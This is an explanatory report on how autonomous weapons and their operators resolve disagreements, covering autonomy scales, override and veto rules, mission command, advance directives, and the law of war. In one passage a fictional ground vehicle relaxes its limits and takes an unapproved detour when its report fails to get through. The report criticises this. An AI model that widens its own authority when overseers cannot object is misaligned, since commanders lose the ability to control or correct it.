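# Settling Disagreements Between Autonomous Systems and Their Operators in Combat

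## What does it mean for a soldier and an autonomous system to disagree?

Armed forces use machines that detect objects, sort them into classes such as "truck" or "patrol boat" and, in some cases, fire on them. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than current artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, went into production in 1978. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that it searches, tracks and fires without input from its crew during the engagement. Systems of that generation have mostly faced missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now widening the range of both targets and places, and on a street or road, a nearby soldier will often be able to see the target too.

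A soldier is the operator if he or she supervises or directs the system during the engagement. The operator and the machine "disagree" when the machine's output or behaviour is incompatible with what the operator believes or wants. The word is shorthand for a conflict between the machine's classification, planned action or programmed goals and the operator's own, since a machine has no opinions. In combat the conflict may last a few seconds, and if nobody resolves it, the weapon will still either fire or hold fire.

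### The checkpoint

An armed ground robot and a soldier, its operator, guard a checkpoint. A vehicle 300 metres away approaches at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so it will arrive in 20 seconds. The robot classifies it as hostile, but the soldier thinks it is civilian. If the robot takes three seconds to classify the vehicle and the soldier takes five more to look at it and read the screen, the vehicle will then be 180 metres away, with 12 seconds left before it arrives.

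A soldier and an autonomous system can each have evidence that the other lacks. At the checkpoint, the soldier may recognise the driver, while the robot's thermal camera may pick up something the soldier cannot see. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a similar scene. Surveillance software around a military camp flags a truck that has turned onto the road to the gate with armed people aboard. The officer on duty may have heard something over the radio that the software has no access to.

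### Four kinds of disagreement

The checkpoint dispute is a conflict of assessment, a disagreement about the facts. A well-known military example runs in the opposite direction. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgment.

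An operator and a machine can also agree on the facts but disagree about the best action. In the camp scenario, the software detects the weapons on the truck and recommends stronger countermeasures. The officer may accept that the people are armed but still hold back to gather more information, or may act before the software recommends anything. At the checkpoint, the soldier and the robot might both treat a vehicle as hostile, but the robot's rules call for firing while the soldier would rather lower the barrier.

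A conflict of control is a disagreement over who is steering or acting, in which each party's inputs work against the other's. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, produced one in the laboratory with a ground robot on a target-search mission. Whenever the robot detected a target, the operator had to take manual control and identify it. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which started a safety procedure that drove the robot back to base. Three indicators on the screen announced the change. Nine of the 13 operators saw none of them because their eyes were fixed on the video image, and they kept trying to steer towards the target as the robot tried to return to base.

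Disagreements over priorities are about which goal should give way, such as the mission or the robot's survival. A second run of the same experiment, with 11 new participants, came close to isolating this kind of disagreement. This time, a message replaced the video image for four seconds, saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine participants handed control back at once. The other two understood the situation but kept driving because they thought the battery would last long enough. They put the target ahead of the robot's safe return, although their reasoning also included a factual guess about the remaining charge. At the checkpoint, a robot might back away from a suspected car bomb to protect itself just when the soldier needs it to block the road.

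These kinds of disagreement overlap, and researchers classify them differently. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, distinguish knowledge conflicts, physical conflicts over a shared resource, and logical conflicts between opposed goals. In one of their examples, two agents control the altitude of the same aircraft, and both want to reach 5,000 feet. One estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and will push the aircraft down, while the other estimates it at 4,000 and will pull it up. An observer would see a struggle for control, but the agents share a goal and disagree only about a fact. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, which is about industrial plants, Wen (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation and then to a difference in action. A conflict can also begin with interpretation or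 action.

The first thing a soldier notices, such as the robot's gun turning towards the car, may be the last link in such a chain. The remedy depends on which link came first. A second camera angle can settle what the vehicle is, but not whether the robot is worth sacrificing. Not every conflict is a fault to design out. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) points out that conflict is undesirable when the human is right but desirable when the machine is right, because it then serves as a warning or a correction. At the checkpoint, nobody yet knows whether the soldier or the robot is right.

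### The score behind the word "hostile"

The robot's classification is based on a numerical score, though it looks like a verdict. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB give an example from a submarine's periscope. Their classifier, trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships, received a picture of a whaling boat. It gave 28% to "training ship", a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. A map of which parts of the image influenced the scores showed that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score. An officer who zooms in can see that it is a harpoon. Software that displayed only the highest-scoring class would show "training ship" and hide how close the result was.

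To turn a score into an action, somebody has to choose a threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on the sorting of alarms in cybersecurity centres, gives a standard formula for it, and the reasoning carries over. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is hostile. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive (firing on a civilian) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative (letting an attacker through). Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Firing is the cheaper choice only when

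*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If killing a civilian and letting an attacker through count as equally bad, the threshold for firing is 0.5. If killing a civilian counts as four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. A robot that gives the approaching vehicle a score of 0.7 would fire under the first threshold and hold fire under the second. Both thresholds assume that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of vehicles scored at 0.7 turn out to be hostile. This may not hold for kinds of vehicle missing from the classifier's training data.

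The costs in the formula are judgments that people make before the engagement, within whatever limits the law sets. Suppose the soldier at the checkpoint would also put the chance of an attack at 70%. The soldier's estimate then matches the robot's, but the soldier objects to the threshold. That dispute is with the commander or engineer who chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier, and who is not there to defend it. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about Lavender, software Israel has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations. Drawing on press reporting, they conclude that its use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

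People also decide what the machine looks for. Sari explains that an autonomous weapon, as usually understood, matches sensor data against a target profile that its operators defined beforehand. A profile such as "vehicle that approaches fast and ignores the signal to stop" fits both a car bomb and a car with bad brakes and a frightened driver. A soldier who overrides the robot for that reason may be objecting only to the profile, not to the robot's sensors or calculations.

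### Two ways for the operator to be wrong

Kahn and colleagues distinguish four outcomes when a machine contradicts its operator, depending on whether the machine was right and whether the operator followed it.

| | Machine's output is correct | Machine's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Operator rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

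Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output when checking it would have revealed the error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own wrong judgment. Kahn and colleagues applied these labels only to rounds in which participants could verify the answer by eye. A soldier who follows a wrong classification in thick fog, with no means of checking it, is not showing automation bias.

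Whether a soldier has shown automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on facts that become known only later. Stopping a robot from firing on a car is a correct rejection if the car holds a family and algorithm aversion if it holds a bomb, even though the soldier does the same thing for the same reasons in both cases. An instruction to "avoid automation bias" therefore doesn't help a soldier decide what to do about a particular car. It can only shape habits and training, and trying to reduce one error can easily produce more of the other.

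### Loops, overrides and silence

Military writers usually describe the operator as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, though finer scales of autonomy exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) ties these terms to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once activated. At the checkpoint, a soldier in the loop would have to approve the shot, and a soldier on the loop could stop it. A soldier out of the loop might learn of the shot only by hearing it.

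Deveraux (2026) calls this vocabulary misleading in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), in the magazine Providence, illustrates the ambiguity with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and finds the target. Whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. Deveraux's objection is a good one for questions of responsibility. In a dispute with 12 seconds left, though, the narrow sense of the terms is still useful because it describes what the operator can do after activation. Deveraux also allows that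 the terms may help to describe a weapon's characteristics.

An override is an action by one party that cancels or replaces what the other has decided or begun. For example, a soldier can stop a robot's gun, and a robot can brake when the soldier drives it towards a ditch. The soldier overrides the system through an interface, which Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes as the means to monitor a weapon and to deactivate or override it. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that because people answer for what the system does, they must be able to take full control of it, which requires both the ability and the time to intervene. A stop button is therefore not enough for an operator who is too busy with a second vehicle to press it in time.

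Authority is the recognised right to make a given decision at a given moment, which is different from the physical ability to carry it out. A soldier may be able to pull the robot's power cable without having the right to, or may have the right to stop the robot but no working radio link. Tessier and Dehais grade authority over a resource, such as the robot's steering, by how firmly one party holds it. The weakest grade is access, which lets a party use the resource when it is free. Pre-emption lets a party take it from the other, and a control guarantee means that the other cannot take it back. If both sides have pre-emption, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) attributes its "conflict for control" to this arrangement, because the robot's control system and the remote operator could each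 override the other and neither was always right.

If the operator says nothing, the machine may act or hold back, depending on the rule it follows. Under a consent rule, it acts only if the operator approves. Under a veto rule, it acts unless the operator objects within a set time. The default is what happens if time runs out before the disagreement is resolved. The choice of rule matters most when the operator is wounded, distracted or cut off. If the soldier at the checkpoint says nothing for ten seconds, a veto rule lets the robot fire on a car that may be carrying a family, while a consent rule lets the car through even if it is carrying a bomb.

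Escalation passes an unresolved disagreement to a higher commander or another source. Wen suggests that a third party might rule on it quickly, and says this should be a human from outside the human-machine pair. At the checkpoint, that person would have to answer the radio, understand the situation and decide before the car arrives.

### What a protocol has to fix in advance

Since so little can happen in 20 seconds, the parties need most of the answers beforehand. A complete protocol specifies six things, which the right-hand column below illustrates with one possible set of answers for the checkpoint.

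| Element | Question | Possible rule at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What counts as a disagreement? | The robot's score exceeds its threshold and the operator has not confirmed "hostile" |
| Authority | Whose decision stands? | The operator's on firing; the robot's on avoiding a collision |
| Time | How long does each party have? | Three seconds for the robot to classify, seven for the operator to answer |
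| Silence | What happens if no answer comes? | The robot holds fire and lowers the barrier |
| Escalation | Who can take over the dispute? | The platoon commander, if at least ten seconds remain |
| Record | What does the system store? | Images, score, threshold, the operator's inputs and the time of each |

Leaving out one element can make the others ineffective. Tessier and Dehais discuss an earlier model in which people and software agents compared their decisions so that the team could detect inconsistencies. They observe that the model supplied a trigger but didn't establish who should have priority. The Pentagon's directive, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set limits to end it or obtain further operator input before continuing. That requirement deals with a machine outside its limits, but the checkpoint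 robot's operator may object even when the robot is well within them.

The elements also constrain one another. In the table, the robot and the operator together use ten seconds, which leaves exactly the ten that escalation requires. If the operator were given one more second, there would not be enough time to involve the platoon commander.

Later decisions depend on the record, though it cannot help the people in the car. Deveraux wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements, possibly with a database like the one the US military keeps for aviation mishaps. In the HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB design, the software logs the information it displays and every click the officer makes in response. For disputes like the one at the checkpoint, the log also has to include the threshold in force at the time. Without it, an investigator who finds that the soldier overrode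 a score of 0.7 cannot tell whether the soldier doubted the robot's reading of the car or the threshold that someone else had set for firing on it.

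## How is the machine's freedom to decide defined?

Engineers usually describe a machine's authority as a level of autonomy, a position on a scale from full manual control to a machine that acts without consulting anyone. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people could remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, to search for and recover objects. The review sets out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer.

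Later authors reworded the scale. The table below condenses the version in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army Research Laboratory review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010). The right-hand column applies each level to the checkpoint robot's gun when the robot's score favours firing and the soldier stays silent.

| Level | The computer's part | Result of the soldier's silence |
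|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the human decides and acts | No shot |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No shot |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No shot |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No shot |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No shot |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The robot fires |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human as necessary | The robot fires |
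| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The robot fires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | The robot fires |
| 10 | Makes all decisions and ignores the human | The robot fires |

Between level 5 and level 6, the operator's silence changes from blocking an action to allowing it. Chen and colleagues describe level 5, the consent rule, as "the computer executes the suggestion with approval from the human operator". At level 6, the veto rule, the operator has "a limited amount of time to veto an action". Sheridan and Verplank's own level 6 was more generous, since the computer had to inform the human in plenty of time to stop it. Neither version specifies the time in seconds.

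The other levels matter less to a dispute over a shot. Levels 1 to 4 all leave the decision with the soldier but shape it differently. If a robot displays "fire" but not "lower the barrier", a soldier in a hurry may not think of the second option. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. The scale has no clear place for a robot that fires by itself while a soldier watches with a hand on the stop button. As at level 7, the robot fires the first burst without consulting the soldier, but the soldier can prevent the second.

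### Rating four functions separately

A robot may be very free to look around but not at all free to shoot, and a single number cannot describe both degrees of freedom. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the machine's work into four functions, so designers can set a level of freedom for each. Chen and colleagues list these functions as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action.

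The next table does this for the checkpoint robot in three modes. The settings are one possible design. The wording of the ten levels best fits choosing an action, so the numbers for the other functions apply only by analogy.

| Function | Patrol | Checkpoint | Missile or drone attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7: aims its own cameras and reports what it finds | 7: as on patrol | 8: aims its own radar and cameras, and shows the raw data only on request |
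| Analysing it | 4: suggests one class, which the soldier can change | 4: as on patrol | 7: settles the class, then displays it |
| Choosing an action | 2: lists options such as follow, signal or ignore | 4: suggests one option, such as firing | 7: chooses to fire, then informs the soldier |
| Carrying it out | 1: the gun is locked and only the soldier can shoot | 5: fires if the soldier approves | 6: fires unless the soldier objects within three seconds |
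| **Who wins a dispute over firing** | The soldier | The soldier, and silence means no shot | The robot, unless the soldier objects in time |

Whoever selects the mode decides whether the soldier or the robot will prevail in a disagreement, before any vehicle or drone has appeared. The separate ratings also determine how the soldier can object. Suppose the robot classifies a low-flying object as an enemy drone, but the soldier thinks it belongs to a neighbouring unit. In checkpoint mode, the soldier can correct the classification, which removes the reason for firing. In attack mode, the soldier cannot change the classification and can only block the shot. If the robot selects the same drone again, the soldier has to block the shot again.

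An approaching drone shows why anyone would accept the right-hand column of the table. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and comes into view 200 metres away arrives in eight seconds. If the robot and the soldier take as long as they did with the car, the soldier approves the shot just as the drone hits. Under the table's veto rule, the robot fires after six seconds, when the drone is still 50 metres away. But the soldier needs five seconds to form a view and has only three to object. Unless the soldier was already watching the drone, a robot nominally at level 6 is effectively operating at level 7.

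Keeping the robot permanently in attack mode would cause problems beyond the risk to cars. Chen and colleagues warn that at level 10 the operator's job shrinks to watching for rare failures, which leads to complacency and then error. They also describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which software helped people diagnose faults while they handled other tasks. The software improved their performance, but those who had worked at the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels wherever people need to keep their manual skills. An operator who has let the robot classify everything for a month may judge vehicles poorly when the robot misclassifies one.

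### Changing the level during a mission

Autonomy is adjustable if its level can change while the system operates. Usage varies, but writers often reserve "adjustable" or "adaptable" for changes that the human makes and "adaptive" for changes that the machine makes.

A soldier who has just turned a switch from "checkpoint" to "attack" will probably remember what silence now means. But turning the switch takes attention, and soldiers most need to delegate when they have the least attention to spare. Adaptive autonomy removes that task by making the change automatically. According to Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, the change can be triggered by a critical event, the operator's measured performance, physiological signs such as those of mental strain, a model of the operator, or some combination of these.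 Their example of a critical event is the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, which would switch on all of an aircraft's defences. Planners can fit event-based triggers to current tactics before the mission, but they have to anticipate the event, and the trigger takes no account of how well the operator is coping.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested automation triggered by the operator's performance. Participants ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle. They identified targets in the aircraft's images, steered the ground vehicle past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that changed position. In one condition they worked unaided. In another, automatic target recognition helped with the aircraft's images throughout. In the adaptive condition, it came on only when a participant's detection of changes on the map fell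 below a threshold. Both kinds of help improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload. Adaptive help improved change detection and reduced workload more than constant help did.

That is good evidence for help that arrives when a person is overloaded, but the mission was reconnaissance, so nobody had to decide whether to stop a shot. On an armed robot, a change in the level of autonomy can also change whose decision prevails, possibly while the operator is looking elsewhere. Suppose the checkpoint robot's radar detects a drone and the robot switches itself to attack mode while the soldier is watching a car and has deliberately not approved a shot at it. If the new mode covers everything within range, the robot can now fire at the car unless the soldier intervenes, whereas a second earlier it needed the soldier's approval.

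Designers can prevent this by setting the level separately for each kind of target, so that the level for drones moves to 6 while the level for cars stays at 5. The operators who missed every warning in Tessier and Dehais's first experiment showed that a notice on the screen is much weaker protection.

Transferring control from machine to human has its own difficulty. In the late 1970s a laboratory at MIT was developing an undersea mechanical arm whose operator could take over from the computer by pulling on a control stick. When the operator did so, the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, and the system had to remove the mismatch in a separate step before the operator could continue. A soldier who takes over a robot's gun in mid-engagement faces a similar mismatch between the soldier's picture of the scene and the one the robot has been acting on.

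*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design concept connected with air traffic management, aims to make such handovers less sudden. The automation detects that it will need help, and the system determines whether, when and how to inform the human. The human responds, and the automation carries out the solution. The timing of the message varies with the situation, but its level of detail stays fixed so people know what to expect. Such warning suits a machine that can detect when it is approaching its limits, but a classifier that gives a civilian car a high hostile score would not provide it.

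### A contract with the pilot

Britain's Ministry of Defence sponsored PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), which combines both kinds of change. PACT came out of the ministry's Cognitive Cockpit project, which studied computer assistance for fast-jet pilots. The scheme reduces the ten levels to six and names most of them with terms soldiers use for support from other units.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
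|---|---|---|
| Under command | Nothing on its own authority | Decides and acts |
| At call | Advise when asked | Asks, decides and acts |
| Advisory | Advise unasked | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| In support | Advise, and act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes it if necessary |
| Automatic | Act alone | Can interrupt |

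Levels apply to individual tasks, not to the whole aircraft. Before a flight, a pilot might set the release of decoy flares to "direct support" and the release of weapons to "in support". If a missile warning then sounds and the pilot does nothing, the computer releases the flares but not the weapons. The pilot can change these settings in flight. The computer can also change them, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to, such as moving the flares to "automatic" when a missile comes within a certain distance. One proposed use was to assist pilots who had lost their sense of which way was up, or to fly the aircraft until they could resume control.

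PACT improves on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale in two respects that matter for disagreements. It lets the human interrupt even at the top level, where the ten-level scale has the computer ignoring the human. The person who agrees to the rule is also the person later subject to it, whereas at the checkpoint someone else may have chosen the robot's threshold months earlier. A pilot who agreed in the morning that the computer may release flares without asking can hardly complain in the afternoon that it usurped the pilot's authority, although the pilot may still regret the agreement.

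PACT's rules, like all event-based triggers, cover only the situations that the pilot and planners thought of. In any other situation, the last setting stays in force whether or not it still makes sense.

### What a single number leaves out

One criticism of the scales is that their models predict people's behavior poorly. In a debate with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They find the gap between prediction and observation frustrating, and want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. They also question whether the levels are useful for design.

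More automation often doesn't reduce human control, so a scale that runs from "human" to "computer" is also misleading in suggesting that it must. If a robot steadies its gun on whatever the soldier has selected and fires only while the soldier holds the trigger, it automates the aiming almost completely, but the soldier has more control over where the bullets go than with a rifle.

The number also does not show differences between actions. Under the checkpoint protocol, the robot needs approval to fire, lowers the barrier if the soldier does not answer, and brakes by itself to avoid a collision. It therefore operates at roughly levels 5, 6 and 7 at once. A soldier told that it is "a level 5 system" would wrongly expect it to wait for approval before lowering the barrier or braking. Level 6 applies whether the soldier has two minutes or two seconds to object, and the number does not specify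 what the robot does when it loses its radio link.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The evidence that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise concerns predictions about human performance. A commander who tells a soldier "level 5 for cars" is setting a rule for what the machine does if the soldier doesn't respond, not predicting the soldier's workload. The scale describes a robot badly, but it is still a short, clear way to label one decision about one kind of target.

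### Commanding the machine instead of supervising it

Some researchers would rather define the machine's freedom by its orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue against "meaningful human control", a widely used standard under which a human operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. They object that constant oversight needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine to human speed. They also object that it does not fit how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command. Direct oversight also becomes harder as the number of machines grows. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, a single operator could redirect about 16 missiles in flight before performance declined.

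Hepworth and colleagues model their alternative on mission command, which has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, how much risk to accept and which limits to respect, and the subordinates decide how to do it. For a robot, somebody has to translate that intent and those limits into a form that software can process. The commander also sets reporting triggers, conditions under which the robot must request a decision. In terms of the four functions, the commander sets the goal and limits, and the robot chooses and carries out actions within them.

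They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences keep the helicopters away. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes to the field hospital: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one off the road, and a slow, steep, well-hidden one. The commander picks the second and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report back at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and notify the commander "with a recommendation" if a departure from the route adds more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and sends a short message. The delay is within its limits, and the commander agrees.

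Mission command between people rests on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot trust anyone, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested system can be enough. In a 2020 assessment, Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could handle a commander's intent, mission orders, shared understanding and disciplined initiative (acting independently within the commander's intent). Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for the last two. They base this largely on the evacuation story, in which the vehicle behaves as its inventors wished. The story illustrates what they mean but is not evidence that a real vehicle would do the same. They themselves write that in existing research machines' understanding "is neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

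Another of their examples shows a practical risk of treating robots as subordinates. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives too much weight to familiar data when it selects a beacon to follow. The soldiers take this for loyalty. Soldiers who misread a harmless quirk this way could also mistake a dangerous malfunction for initiative.

### Writing the decisions down beforehand

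Three years earlier, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had used the same phrase, "advance control directive", for a stricter arrangement. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. An advance control directive would do something similar for a commander who will be unable to intervene because the action is too fast, too slow to hold anyone's attention, or out of radio contact.

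Most of the work comes before deployment. The commander goes through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts at a speed people can follow, slowing down an exchange of cyberattacks, for example, or speeding up a month of underwater surveillance. The commander then signs a directive that describes the system, the conditions it can cope with, the missions and parameters covered, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for the one that fits. It cannot deviate from those actions. It records what it does and sends the record to the commander when contact resumes.

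Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon should have such a directive if it is justified, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable. The commander's signature should also reflect an informed decision. A commander who saw only part of the facts has not really made the decision, much like a patient who agreed to treatment based on misleading information.

Devitt also acknowledges a weakness in the medical comparison. Much research has found that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and no conversation covers every way it might develop. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can have a limited set of functions, and that planners may be able to cover a subset of them acceptably. Yet in the same chapter Devitt argues that commanders need room to depart from plans, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands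 War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. By Devitt's own account, a machine under a directive has no room to depart from it.

### When the orders do not fit

The evacuation story contains a case the commander did not foresee. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7% to the journey. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, as ordered, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when contact returns.

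The commander had set a limit and a duty to report, but had not said what the vehicle should do if a report failed. Hepworth and colleagues let the vehicle relax its constraints in that case to serve the commander's intent, so its authority grows when nobody can object. The outcome in the story is good because the detour happens to be safe. If the commander had just learned that friendly artillery was about to shell the ground it crosses, the vehicle would still have made the same choice, for the same reasons, with a casualty on board. Approval that arrives when the vehicle is already halfway round the tree has little effect on the decision.

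Even the 5% limit is ambiguous. It applies to departures from the route, so the earlier slowdown for dust may not count towards it. If the slowdown does count, and the 7% is added to it, the total delay is 9–10%, about twice what the commander allowed. A human driver would probably guess which reading the commander meant, but software must be told which one to use.

Under an advance control directive, the same tree can stop the vehicle. If the directive covers a blocked track without radio contact, the vehicle follows its instructions. If not, the vehicle has no authorised way round and stops, leaving the wounded soldier waiting. The directive's safety procedures could include a general fallback, but Devitt's outline has no separate entry for situations that match none of the scenarios. The freer model looks better for this mission, since a poor detour usually delays the vehicle by minutes,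 while the soldier may die if it stops.

The balance changes when the robot has a gun. Suppose the checkpoint robot's orders allow it to fire without approval on any vehicle that approaches fast and ignores the signal to stop. A car does both, but the soldier next to the robot hears shooting behind it, sees a bandaged passenger and concludes that the driver is fleeing. Under a directive, the robot finds a scenario that fits and fires. It can't detect that the case is new because it doesn't compare the features that make it new. An enemy can also produce false matches on purpose. Devitt mentions cardboard wheels that lead a classifier to report a truck with 95% confidence. Under mission command, an order to keep attackers out and spare civilians might lead the robot to lower the barrier, but firing also fits that order if the robot's score for "hostile" is high enough.

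For decisions about force, limiting the robot to a closed list of permitted actions is safer than letting it act on its own initiative, provided that it holds fire whenever nothing on the list fits. That condition would not save this driver, because the car fits the list. Holding fire would also be the wrong default against an incoming drone, because people at the post can die if the robot doesn't shoot.

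The soldier's objection could save the driver, and the two models treat it differently. In the evacuation story, only the commander and the vehicle have any say over the route, so the medic who loads the casualty has none. Devitt's outline allows for duties of subordinates who are beside the machine, including intervening "as appropriate". A directive for the checkpoint would have to replace that phrase with a specific rule that any soldier at the barrier may stop the gun, and that the robot may not fire on that car again until someone has approved it.

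## What do law and military policy say about overriding the machine?

No treaty expressly requires armies to give operators a way to stop an autonomous weapon from firing. The law of war requires people to call off an attack once they learn that its target is unlawful, but it doesn't specify how. US policy is more detailed, and a US Senate committee has approved stricter rules. States at the United Nations have spent three years drafting common language but haven't agreed on whether it should be binding.

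### The duty to call off an attack

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Before an attack, those who plan it or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The attack must later be cancelled or suspended if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

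Article 57 places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, but does not specify who has the duty to cancel it. Lawyers generally read the duty to cancel as applying to the people who carry out the attack, since they are often the first to see that something is wrong. A soldier who sees children on the back seat must therefore stop the robot if possible, regardless of the score or who chose the threshold. The soldier does not have to prove that the car is harmless, because suspending the attack satisfies the rule. Suspension carries a risk, however, because a five-second pause lets the car come 75 metres closer.

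Usually the soldier will have only a doubt, rather than a clear view of children. Under Article 50 of the same protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply this presumption only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment, and that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The law therefore contains no number to compare with the robot's 0.7, but it does bear on the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot could fire when there is nearly an even chance that the people in the car are civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that they are.

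If the robot's score is 0.95 and the soldier has only a vague unease, the usual legal test is whether the soldier judged reasonably on the information available at the time. That information includes the score, so the soldier must consider it but need not defer to it.

The soldier may instead want to fire on a vehicle that the robot classifies as a civilian bus. Article 57 places no duty on the robot, because the law of war binds people and the parties to a conflict, though this doesn't settle whether anyone should build a robot that refuses the order. But a warning on the screen can make it "become apparent" that the target is civilian, and a soldier who fires without looking again will struggle to claim later that nothing indicated this. If the robot logged its classification but never displayed it, the soldier had no warning from it, and investigators should turn to whoever designed the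 display.

Neither the United States nor Turkey is a party to the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, regards the duty to cancel as customary law, which would bind both countries anyway. States do not always accept such claims. According to a UN transcript from September 2026, Turkey told the UN drafting group that accepting the word "must" in several paragraphs did not mean it recognised those paragraphs as settled customary law.

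### What the Pentagon requires

The best-known national policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase covers the commander's judgment as well as the operator's. A commander who decides at noon to leave the robot on a particular road until dusk has exercised judgment over force, even if nobody makes a decision about any particular car. The Congressional Research Service explains that US officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term and do not equate human judgment with manual control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation that wants binding limits on such weapons, criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clearing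 up its ambiguity. The criticism is fair as far as disputes go, because the phrase leaves unclear whether "appropriate" includes a stop button for the soldier.

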